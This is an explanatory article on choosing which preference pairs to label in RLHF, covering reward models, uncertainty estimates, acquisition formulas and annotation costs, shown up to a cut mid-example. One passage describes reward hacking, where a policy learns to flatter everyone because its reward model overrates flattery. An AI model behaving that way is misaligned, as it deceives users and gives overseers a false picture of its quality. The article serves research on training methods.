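# The Economics of Asking for Human Feedback Where a Reward Model Is Least Certain

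## Reward models, preference labels and the choice of what to ask

A reward model scores how good an AI system's answer is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on human judgements, then use its scores to train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For each judgement, called a preference label, a paid annotator records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. No developer can afford a label for every pair of answers a language model could write, so someone has to choose which pairs to ask about.

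The simplest rule for choosing which pairs to label is uniform sampling, which gives every candidate pair the same chance. Another is to ask about the pairs on which the reward model is least certain, on the theory that labels there improve the model more. This uncertainty-guided querying is a form of active learning, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes as choosing data points strategically so that a learner reaches a desired performance with as few labels as possible.

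### From two answers to a score

Lambert gives a typical comparison in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. Answer A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B says it is because of how light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks A, and that choice is the preference label.

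Developers ask for comparisons because judging is easier than writing. Most people can tell which of two explanations is better even if they couldn't write the better one themselves. But the label is only modest evidence. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that annotators work under instructions and time pressure, and may reward a confident tone even when the answer is false.

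Developers usually build the reward model from a language model that they have already fine-tuned to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, describes removing the last layer, which normally turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word, and training the network to output a single number instead. Given a prompt and an answer A, the converted model returns a score, r(A).

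Annotators never supply such a number, so the training has to infer scores from choices. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each item a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is exp(r), the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If the reward model gives the Rayleigh answer 1.5 and the vague one 0.3, the difference is 1.2. The model then predicts that an annotator will prefer the Rayleigh answer with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 77% of the time. Scores of 101.5 and 100.3 would give the same prediction, since only the difference enters the formula. A raw score therefore means nothing on its own, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic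 regression on reward differences.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty on each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator picks A in the example, the penalty is about 0.26. If the annotator picks B, it is about 1.46, and the correction to the scores is more than three times as strong. A label that confirms a confident prediction changes the scores little, which suggests that some labels are worth more than others.

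### From a score to a trained language model

With the reward model in hand, the human annotators can step back. The language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. In this setting researchers call the language model the policy. The quantity that training tries to raise is

average score − β × KL(policy, starting model),

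where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's answers have drifted from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of drifting. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain the second term as a way to preserve abilities that the model acquired earlier.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method, trains the policy directly from the preference labels, without a separate reward model. The policy implicitly gives each answer a score, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. DPO users buy the same labels, so they also have to choose which ones to buy.

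### Choosing, buying and retraining

Much of RLHF practice treats the preference dataset as what *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) calls "a fixed, static artifact". Uncertainty-guided querying instead builds the dataset in rounds. The developer gathers candidate questions, each made up of a prompt and two different answers, and ranks them using an acquisition function, a formula that scores candidates. Annotators label the top-ranked candidates, and the developer retrains the reward model with the new labels added to the earlier ones. Retraining shifts the model's uncertainty, so pairs that looked informative before may now look settled, and the next ranking comes out differently. The process repeats until the budget runs out. Before the reward model has been trained on any labels, there is little basis for estimating where it is uncertain, and the natural remedy is to choose the first batch at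 random.

How much selection can help depends on where the candidate pairs come from. When the developer has a fixed pool, such as an existing dataset, and decides only which pairs to label, selection can do no better than the best pairs in the pool. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the labels may teach coarse preferences about format or refusal and nothing about subtle truthfulness.

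The alternative is to have a language model write new answers and pick two of them to compare. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) base their argument in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* on extra answers being cheap to generate and human labels being expensive. Ten answers to a prompt can be paired in 45 ways, so a thousand prompts yield 45,000 candidate pairs, of which the developer might label a thousand.

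Timing is a separate matter. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper, set out the options:

- In offline collection, the starting model writes all the answers. The developer buys all the labels, fits the reward model, and only then trains the policy.
- In online collection, the current policy writes a small batch of answers, annotators label it, and the developer updates the reward model and the policy before the next batch.
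- Periodic collection lies in between, with a few large rounds, each using answers from the latest policy.

Answers written by the current version of the model are called on-policy. The case for labelling them is that a policy in training moves towards answers the starting model rarely wrote, so labels on the starting model's answers may leave the reward model untested on the answers the policy comes to write. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues formally that the intermediate policies of an online run should cover the best policy's answers much better than an old dataset does.

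Logistics make it hard to run a loop that needs fresh human judgements every few minutes. In Lambert's account, outside vendors deliver labels in weekly batches under contracts that might run for six weeks, and they schedule annotators for high-demand subjects weeks ahead. Collecting labels from paid annotators will therefore often be closer to the periodic pattern.

The two distinctions are independent. Han and colleagues, for example, generate new answers but collect labels offline, choosing every pair before anyone has labelled one. A method that chooses uncertain pairs online may beat random choice offline simply because its answers are more recent. A study can therefore show that selection itself saves money only if its random baseline draws on the same candidates on the same schedule.

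### Two kinds of uncertainty

"Least certain" is ambiguous because uncertainty can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more information could reduce it, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing itself. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions: whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would put both at fifty-fifty. A dictionary would settle the second question (it means head), but no amount of study would let anyone predict how a fair coin will land.

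Preference labels can involve both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If one answer explains a mortgage in two crisp sentences and another in two careful pages, half the annotators may prefer the short one and half the long one, for good reasons. A reward model that predicts 50% is then exactly right, and because the uncertainty is aleatoric, a hundred more labels on such pairs would leave the prediction at 50%. The model may also predict 50% for a question about maritime insurance if none of the labels so far cover that subject. This uncertainty is epistemic, since the model has not learned what separates a good answer from a bad one, while annotators who know the field would agree almost unanimously. A few labels could remove most of it.

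A developer should want to pay for labels on insurance but not on the mortgage pair. An ordinary reward model can't distinguish the two cases because it returns only a single score for each answer. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, observes that such a point estimate leaves out the uncertainty that comes from having limited preference data. Distinguishing the cases requires an additional method, such as an ensemble of several reward models, or of several output layers on one model, whose disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

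The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less firm than the coin example suggests. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that what counts as irreducible depends on how the problem is described, and that adding a feature can make two overlapping classes separable. If the mortgage prompt said whether the reader was a first-time buyer in a hurry or a law student, this better question might remove much of the disagreement among annotators, which more labels of the same kind would not do.

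### What the money should buy

Han and colleagues state the economic problem in a form that fits most of the research. The budget is fixed at n labels. A design D is a rule that gives each candidate pair some probability of going to an annotator, and uniform sampling is the design that makes these probabilities equal. Training on n labels bought according to D produces a policy π(D). The goal is to find the design that maximizes the average J(π(D)), where J is the training objective given earlier with people's true preferences in place of the reward model's scores.

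Many studies keep the same budget and freedom to choose but use a narrower goal, the accuracy of the reward model, measured as the share of held-out pairs that it ranks as people did. For both versions, the natural measure is the label-efficiency gain, which is the number of labels that uniform sampling needs to reach a given quality divided by the number that the selective method needs. If uniform sampling needs 10,000 labels and a selective method reaches the same quality with 4,000, the gain is 2.5.

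The best reward model does not always produce the best final model, partly because some knowledge about rewards changes no decision. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes are unknown. The map holds a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn, and the robot can take only four steps. Only two routes could turn out to be best. Both pick up the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A learner that tried to model all the person's tastes accurately would ask about all four foods, twice as many items. For a language model, the equivalent of an unnecessary question is a label on a kind of answer that the policy will never write.

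Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If a reward model scores three of a policy's common answers 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, in the correct order, its accuracy on them is perfect, but training on those scores barely pushes the policy towards the best answer. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the training time needed for a given improvement. The bound is proportional to the variance of the scores across the policy's own likely answers, raised to the power of minus one third, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises it tenfold. They also prove, for a simplified class of policies, that training can be far slower with a perfectly accurate reward model than with a very inaccurate one. Because the variance depends on which answers the policy tends to write, a reward model that works well for one language model may work badly for another.

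Reward-model accuracy, which Lambert calls "a proxy for a proxy" in *Lecture 8*, counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes do more harm than others. Training against the reward model pushes the policy toward high-scoring answers, including bad answers that the reward model overrates, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. If a reward model overrates flattery, and flattering answers appear in one test pair in a hundred, the flaw will barely lower its accuracy, but the policy may learn to flatter everyone.

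Uncertainty is also only a stand-in for the value of an answer. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early and influential paper on learning rewards from comparisons, chose its questions by how much an ensemble of reward models disagreed, and described this method as "a crude approximation". The paper said it would be ideal to choose by the expected value of the information, which is how much better the outcome is likely to be once the answer is known.

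## What a human judgement costs an AI laboratory

Whether an answer is worth buying depends on its price, and the annotator's pay is only part of that. A developer also pays a supplier to find and manage annotators, pays for second opinions, and pays for work that it then throws away. Before the first label arrives, someone has to write instructions and recruit people. Put together,

price of a usable label = (hourly pay × hours per judgement × supplier's mark-up × judgements per label) / share of labels kept + fixed costs / number of usable labels.

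The price per label is constant, so that part of the bill doubles when the developer buys twice as many labels. Fixed costs are roughly the same for a thousand labels or a hundred thousand, so they make up a larger share of the bill for small projects.

### Minutes, pay and waste

People need about a minute to judge ordinary chatbot answers. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed 21 people on 100 items in each of two datasets and found a mean of 56 to 57 seconds, after removing pauses of more than 30 seconds. Long answers to hard questions take far longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed about seven minutes (419 seconds) to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult query.

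Annotators probably spend much of that time reading carefully, because a fuller protocol that also had them mark particular passages took only 36 seconds more. The researchers could build about ten training pairs from the marked passages, compared with one from a choice alone. Other additions take much longer. Participants in *PERSONAJUDGE* spent nearly five minutes per item explaining their reasoning aloud, about five times as long as they spent on the judgement.

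Pay varies even more than time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports paying $14 an hour to people recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies study participants. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, paid $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, or 30 cents a label. At the high end, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, lists recruiters' offers of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers.

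*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives a rare itemized cost for 5,000 labels, collected for a project on detecting hate speech in TikTok comments. The annotators earned £18 for a test, £54 for a pilot and £162 for the main work, and Prolific's fee added £77.92. The total came to $416, or 8.3 cents a label. The fee equalled a third of the annotators' pay, and nearly a third of that pay was for the test and the pilot. The price per label is low because the task was quick. At the project's rate of £9 an hour, the pay covers about 19 seconds per comment.

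Some of the judgements a developer pays for are unusable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 main judgements, about 15.5%, for reasons such as failed attention checks. Another 148 were ties. The researchers found that people often reversed slight preferences when asked again, and trained only on the 291 pairs with strong preferences. By that standard, each usable label cost more than three times as much as each judgement collected.

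Having several annotators judge the same pair multiplies the cost. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes HelpSteer2, a dataset in which three to five annotators judged each pair. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports a cost of 6.3 yuan per pair for three annotators, so a single judgement would have cost about 2.1 yuan.

The fixed costs are the hardest to estimate. Before work starts, the buyer and supplier must agree on instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. Developers use the first weekly batches partly to calibrate the work, and expect to discard more of them than of later ones. Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, and thinks millions of dollars are probably spent on preference data that never reaches a final model.

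### What the suppliers keep

Mercor, a three-year-old company, recruits professionals to train and test AI models. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that the company had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of the first-half revenue came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

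Gross revenue counts everything customers pay, including the money Mercor passes on to its contractors. A Chinese summary of the same article, 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), puts the contractors' share at about two-thirds. On that basis, they received roughly $410 million of the $614 million and Mercor kept about $205 million, from which it still has to pay its own staff and computing bills. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after such direct costs, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

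According to the summary, Mercor's revenue also reached an annualized $2 billion in June, though the company had never earned that much in a year. The annualized figure is June's revenue multiplied by twelve, so Mercor brought in about $167 million that month, compared with an average of $102 million a month over the half-year.

The summary is second-hand and contains at least one error, since it describes the 70% rise as growth over the first half of 2025. But according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (August 2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. That fits the $1.3 billion implied by the summary's figures (two-thirds of $2 billion), given that Mercor was still growing.

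The Star's figures of $4 million a day and 30,000 contractors work out to about $133 per contractor per day. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), which describes expert annotation as precarious work, mentions rates of $150 an hour or more. At $150 an hour, the average contractor would be working less than an hour a day, so most contractors either earn much less than the advertised rates or get few hours.

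For a developer, the important number is the supplier's mark-up. If a supplier keeps a third of what it charges, the developer pays 50% more than the annotator receives, so an attorney who receives $400 an hour costs $600. Mercor expects its margin to rise to 46% in 2027, according to 茄子. At that margin, the same attorney would cost about $740.

### Two worked prices

These figures are enough for a rough price for one label from a generalist and one from an expert.

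| | Generalist | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour | $14 | $150 |
| Time per judgement | 1 minute | 7 minutes |
| Pay per judgement | $0.23 | $17.50 |
| With the supplier's share | $0.31 | $26.25 |
| With a second judgement on one pair in ten | $0.34 | $28.88 |
| After discarding 15.5% of labels | $0.41 | $34.17 |
| Fixed costs, spread over 10,000 usable labels | $0.50 | $5.00 |
| Price of a usable label | $0.91 | $39.17 |

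The supplier adds a third to the generalist's pay, as Prolific did in the TikTok project, and half to the expert's, in line with Mercor's recent margin. The other inputs are assumptions: a tenth of pairs get a second judgement, the developer pays for discarded work, and experts' labels fail as often as those in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. The fixed costs of $5,000 for generalists and $50,000 for experts are guesses.

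Published estimates for generalists are of the same order of magnitude. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to build reward models, reports 10 seconds to 5 minutes and $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated $0.67 by applying a Google Cloud list price of 11 cents per 50 words to a 304-word comparison. That estimate excludes the cost of training annotators.

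For experts, the best check is *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which had practising lawyers assess AI-written legal work. It valued the lawyers' time at about $48,500, using $125 an hour for some and $1,000 an hour for others. Many of the lawyers worked for free, so this is an estimate of what their time was worth, not the amount paid. The estimate comes to about $16 for each of the 3,069 judgements, close to the $17.50 of pay in the table.

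At the table's prices, a $500,000 contract would buy about 1.2 million labels from generalists or 13,000 from experts. If a selective method did the work of 10,000 labels with 5,000, it would save about $2,000 on generalists or $171,000 on experts, before the cost of running the selection. The generalists' bill would fall by 22% and the experts' by 44%. The percentages differ because fixed costs make up more than half of the generalists' bill but only an eighth of the experts'.

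### Labels against computing power

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the marginal computing power for training.

One study estimated the cost of labelling by adding up revenue estimates for major suppliers, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. It estimated the cost of computing by adding up published estimates for leading models released in 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 2. It then divided the labelling total by the computing total.

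The two totals cover different things. The computing total includes only the final training run of each model, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge in their footnotes. It excludes earlier research and development and the cost of building data centres. The labelling total covers everything the suppliers sold, including data for experiments, for abandoned models and for customers that trained none of the six. If the laboratories spent more than 3.1 times as much on all their training and experiments as on those final runs, computing was the larger expense. However, the labelling total excludes work that developers did in-house.

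Zhu and Kang report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3. They attribute the labelling figure largely to Mercor. An average of the companies' separate growth rates would explain it better than growth in the whole market. The whole market can hardly have grown that much, because Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, when Mercor was far smaller.

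Two case studies rest on a different assumption, that human labelling costs $100 per example. Training MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, took about 140,000 examples and $500,000 of computing. Human labelling would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. Training SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries, took 600 examples and $360 of computing, so labelling would have cost about 167 times as much. The $100 is a guess at what a person would charge for a worked problem with a checkable answer, and a preference label costs less.

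Together, the estimates make it plausible that human data was a major expense in 2024, but they do not show how much of that money was spent on comparisons.

### From comparisons to grading criteria

Laboratories do not publish what they spend on comparisons alone. Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and says that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Older projects are a poor guide to a laboratory's budget in 2026. Meta collected the data for Llama 2, released in 2023, in 14 stages, but models and training methods have changed greatly since then.

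The suppliers have visibly changed what they sell. Two newer products are rubrics, which are grading criteria written by experts, and task environments. A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular task must contain and what should lose it points. A legal memo, for example, might gain points for naming the right statute and lose them for citing an invented case. A person or an AI judge can apply the rubric to any number of answers. A task environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a company's accounting software, in which an AI agent practises a job and gets a score for the result.

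Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), says the money will go towards evaluations, post-training and more practice environments. Foody also cites the purchase of Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in.

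Rubrics and environments replace a cost per label with a fixed cost. An expert may need hours to write a good rubric, but it can then be used to score thousands of answers without taking more of the expert's time. A comparison covers only the two answers the annotator saw, so a developer who wants to learn about new on-policy answers has to buy more comparisons.

Comparisons still have advantages. Yang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce legal work at three intended levels of quality, then asked lawyers either to compare pieces or to score them against expert rubrics. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the intended order and 0 is no relation, comparisons averaged 0.908 and rubrics 0.150. Comparisons also took less than half the time. The result covers 30 legal tasks and one way of making answers worse, so it may not carry over to other fields. But it suggests that developers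 will keep buying comparisons where experts can recognize quality more easily than they can define it.

### Do close comparisons cost more?

The worked prices assume that every label from the same kind of annotator is equally expensive. That may not hold for uncertainty-guided querying, because people may also struggle with the pairs a reward model is least certain about. If those pairs take longer to label or need more repeat labels, a method can save a larger share of the labels than of the money. In part-of-speech tagging, the best selection method depended on whether researchers counted the items labelled or the hours spent.

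Theory predicts that people take longer to choose between options they value almost equally. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) starts from evidence in psychology that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that response times cost almost nothing to record and can make learning from choices more efficient.

Response times did not help when Kaufmann and colleagues tried them on MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 answer pairs with four judgements each. The recorded times were a poor guide to how strongly people preferred an answer, perhaps because they included time spent on extra questions and written justifications. Agreement among the four annotators was a much better guide, and a reward model trained with it matched ordinary training on a standard benchmark with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring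 agreement takes four judgements per pair, so 70 pairs require 280 judgements, while ordinary training would need 100 judgements for 100 pairs.

De Langis and colleagues measured reading more directly. They blurred the text so that participants had to uncover it with the mouse, and collected three judgements on each of 1,000 pairs of answers. Annotators who disagreed with one another read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315 for those who agreed. They were also more likely to go back and forth between the two answers. But the difference in speed was only 7%, or about six seconds on two answers of average length. People did not re-read more often when the two answers were similar in meaning.

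The evidence on disagreement is stronger. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that experts agreed less when the AI systems they compared were close in quality, and substantially more when the comparison included only a strong, a middling and a weak system. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated their judgements after three days. They chose the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. This difference is in the expected direction, but the numbers are small enough that it could be due to chance.

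A simple model shows what such a gap would cost. Suppose an annotator picks the better answer 85% of the time on clear pairs and 71% of the time on close ones, which would produce roughly those repeat rates if each mistake were independent. A label on a close pair would then carry less information for the same price. A majority vote of five annotators on a close pair would be right about 85% of the time, the same as one annotator on a clear pair, but a developer may do better to spend the money on single labels for more pairs.

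Disagreement doesn't always mean that a choice is close. *Diverging Preferences* found annotators on opposite sides in about 39% of MultiPref pairs, even after excluding pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Some of these annotators had clear and opposing views, and each may have decided quickly.

None of these experiments chose pairs by a reward model's uncertainty, so the extra cost of labelling uncertain pairs remains unmeasured. It probably depends on the kind of uncertainty. Labels on the mortgage pair might be cheap but would be wasted. Maritime insurance would need only a few labels, but specialists would have to provide them, at a price closer to $39 than 91 cents.

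## How uncertainty is measured and turned into a question

A developer who wants to pay for labels on maritime insurance but not on the mortgage pair needs a number that is high for the first and low for the second. To produce it, the developer estimates the reward model's uncertainty and applies an acquisition function to rank the candidates. Some methods of estimating uncertainty take far more computing power than others.

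### Estimating uncertainty

The estimate that takes the least computation is the reward model's own predicted probability. The developer scores both answers, puts the difference through the Bradley-Terry formula, and treats a result near 50% as a sign of uncertainty. Each answer needs only one score, so the 45,000 candidate pairs from a thousand prompts with ten answers each take 10,000 runs of the model. But the probability doesn't distinguish the mortgage pair from the insurance pair, and the model may predict 90% for an unfamiliar pair for no good reason, in which case this method won't mark the pair as uncertain.

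To build an ensemble, the developer trains several reward models from different random starting points, either on the same labels or on random resamples of them. The standard deviation of the models' scores for an answer measures their disagreement about it. The scores should be close where there are many labels, but the different starting points should keep them apart where there are few. Five full reward models cost about five times as much to train and run as one.

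An ensemble takes much less compute when its members share most of the network. *RewardUQ* tested a version in which a language model with fixed weights converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and 20 small output networks, called heads, each score the embedding. If the embedding has 4,096 numbers, the heads have about 11 million weights in total, a tiny addition to a model with 8 billion.

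Heads that read the same embedding can drift towards the same function, so training penalises them for moving far from their random starting weights. A second penalty keeps each head's scores centred on zero. Without it, one head could score every answer 100 points higher than another and still make the same prediction for every pair, because only score differences affect the predictions. The standard deviation across heads would then be huge but would not measure uncertainty.

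*RewardUQ* also tested two methods that adjust the language model itself. One is an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify every layer, so each answer goes through the network eight times. The other, Monte Carlo dropout, trains one model and scores each answer 20 times, each time switching off a different random set of the units that feed the output. Both methods required so much computing that the researchers ran them only on models of up to 4 billion parameters. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, cite evidence that dropout approximates the true uncertainty poorly.

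Bayesian methods start from a probability distribution over the model's parameters and update it with the labels. The result, the posterior, says which parameter values remain plausible. For a whole network this is hopeless, because even a simple bell-shaped posterior needs a table with one row and one column per parameter. For 8 billion parameters that is 64 billion billion entries. The usual remedy is to treat only the last layer this way. If z is an answer's embedding and θ the last layer's weights, the score is θ·z, and its uncertainty is

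u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + Σ p(1 − p)(z_A − z_B)(z_A − z_B)ᵀ.

The sum runs over the pairs labelled so far, and λ sets the strength of the prior assumption that the weights are small. H records the directions in which labelled pairs have differed, so u is large for an answer whose embedding points in a direction in which few labelled pairs have differed. With 4,096 numbers in the embedding, H has about 17 million entries, which is easy to handle.

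*RewardUQ* left out the p(1 − p) weights, as earlier work had done, because they change with every retraining and keeping them would mean recomputing the whole sum each time. Without the weights, the estimate depends on which pairs annotators have labelled but not on which answers they chose.

Zhou and Biyik keep the Bayesian treatment for the whole network but let its parameters vary only along a few directions. After each label they update the posterior with an extended Kalman filter, which needs only the newest label, whereas an ensemble retrains every member on all the labels so far. In simulated control tasks their method was much faster than four alternatives and needed no more labels, but they did not test it on language models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses an epistemic neural network, which also represents a distribution over reward functions.

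### Comparing the estimates

*RewardUQ* compared the 20 heads, the LoRA ensemble, dropout and the Bayesian last layer under the same conditions. The researchers trained each on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs and tested it on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

Each method gave every answer a score with an interval around it. A prediction counted as confident if the intervals of the two answers did not overlap. The main measure was

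confident and right / (right + 0.2 × wrong) − confident and wrong / (wrong + 0.2 × right).

Suppose a method ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly, 400 of them confidently, and is confident in 20 of its 200 mistakes. Its result is 400/840 − 20/360, or about 0.42. If it were confident in 100 of those mistakes, the result would fall to 0.20.

The Bayesian last layer had the best results in most settings, but it did worse than the 20 heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The researchers started with either Qwen 3, a family of general language models, or versions of those models that the Skywork-Reward-V2 project had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Methods that rely on a fixed embedding did much better with the Skywork versions. With plain Qwen 3, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble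 and dropout, which can adjust the embedding during training.

This makes sense because a small head can only use distinctions that the embedding already contains. If the embedding places a sound answer about insurance law close to an unsound one, all 20 heads will give the two similar scores, and their agreement will be little evidence that the scores are right. The cheapest uncertainty estimates therefore work best on top of a reward model already trained on millions of labels. Developers can download such a model for free, but it may help less in a specialist field that those labels barely covered.

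Gains on the main measure shrank as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Most methods were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that their predicted probabilities were close to actual frequencies, with an average gap generally below 10 percentage points. However, the intervals from the 20 heads became much less reliable on the plain 32-billion-parameter model.

The study did not use any of the estimates to choose which pairs to label. Its measure also treats all pairs with overlapping intervals alike, whereas a developer has to rank them. A method could therefore do well in the comparison and still choose poor questions.

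### Formulas for choosing pairs

The K members of an ensemble give probabilities p₁ to p_K that an annotator will choose answer A, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities. Samples from a Bayesian posterior can replace the ensemble members.

**Closeness to 50%.** The score is the entropy of the average prediction,

h(p̄) = −p̄ log₂ p̄ − (1 − p̄) log₂(1 − p̄),

which is 1 bit at 50% and falls to 0 at certainty. Truong, in *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, gives two other versions, which use the gap between the two probabilities or the probability of the less likely outcome. When there are only two outcomes, all three produce the same ranking. The formula works with a single reward model, but it has a known failing. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, point to demonstrations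 in which such a rule kept asking about cases where the answers were simply noisy.

**Variance across the ensemble.** The score is the average of (p_k − p̄)² over the members. It isolates the epistemic part of the uncertainty, because the total variance of a label splits exactly in two:

p̄(1 − p̄) = variance across members + average of p_k(1 − p_k).

The last term is the noise that the members expect in the label itself, which is the aleatoric part.

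**Expected information gain.** Houlsby and colleagues proposed a rule called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. It scores each pair by how much its label should reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Calculating that directly would mean updating the model once for every possible label on every candidate, or 40,000 times for 20,000 pairs. But information is symmetrical: a label reveals as much about the parameters as the parameters reveal about the label. The same quantity is therefore

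h(p̄) − average of h(p_k),

which needs only the predictions already in hand. The score is high when the average prediction is uncertain but the individual members are confident, so that they must be contradicting one another.

Thompson sampling builds a pair of answers instead of ranking existing pairs. The developer picks one ensemble member at random and takes the answer it scores highest among all the answers to a prompt, then does the same with a second random draw. If the two answers differ, they form the question. If they are the same, the developer draws again or moves to another prompt. Labels therefore go to answers that might be the best, and two bad answers are rarely compared, however uncertain their order.

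**Fisher information.** Statisticians use this quantity to measure how precisely data pin down an unknown number. Here the unknown is d, the difference between the two answers' scores, and p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). Let y be 1 if the annotator picks A and 0 if the annotator picks B. The logarithm of the label's probability is

L = y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

A small change in d changes p at the rate p(1 − p). By the chain rule, L then changes at the rate y(1 − p) − (1 − y)p, which simplifies to y − p. The Fisher information is the average square of this rate. The annotator picks A with probability p, which makes the rate 1 − p, and picks B with probability 1 − p, which makes it −p. So the information in one label is

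p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

If a reward model gives one answer a probability p of beating the other, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p). This is highest, at 0.25, when the two answers are equally likely to win, and falls to 0.029 when one has a 97% chance. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, whose result reveals little about either player's strength.

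After n labels on a pair of answers, the standard error of the score difference d is roughly 1 / √(n p(1 − p)). A hundred labels give a standard error of 0.2 when the answers are evenly matched (p = 0.5). When labelers prefer one answer 97% of the time (p = 0.97), the same precision takes about 860 labels.

When the score is θ·z, each label contributes a matrix, p(1 − p)(z_A − z_B)(z_A − z_B)ᵀ, and the matrices add up over a batch. D-optimal design chooses the batch whose total has the largest determinant, which minimizes the volume of the region of plausible values for θ. G-optimal design minimizes the largest remaining uncertainty about any single pair.

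The formula favours the mortgage pair because its predicted probability is exactly 50%. It measures the information in one more label but doesn't account for how much a developer still needs. A hundred labels on that pair already supply 25 units of information, so another adds only 1%. Shen and colleagues therefore include a version of D-optimal design that counts the information from earlier labels and gives well-covered questions lower priority.

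### Three pairs and five reward models

Suppose an ensemble of five reward models predicts how often people will choose the first answer in each of three pairs:

- Pair A gets 0.5 from all five.
- Pair B gets 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5.
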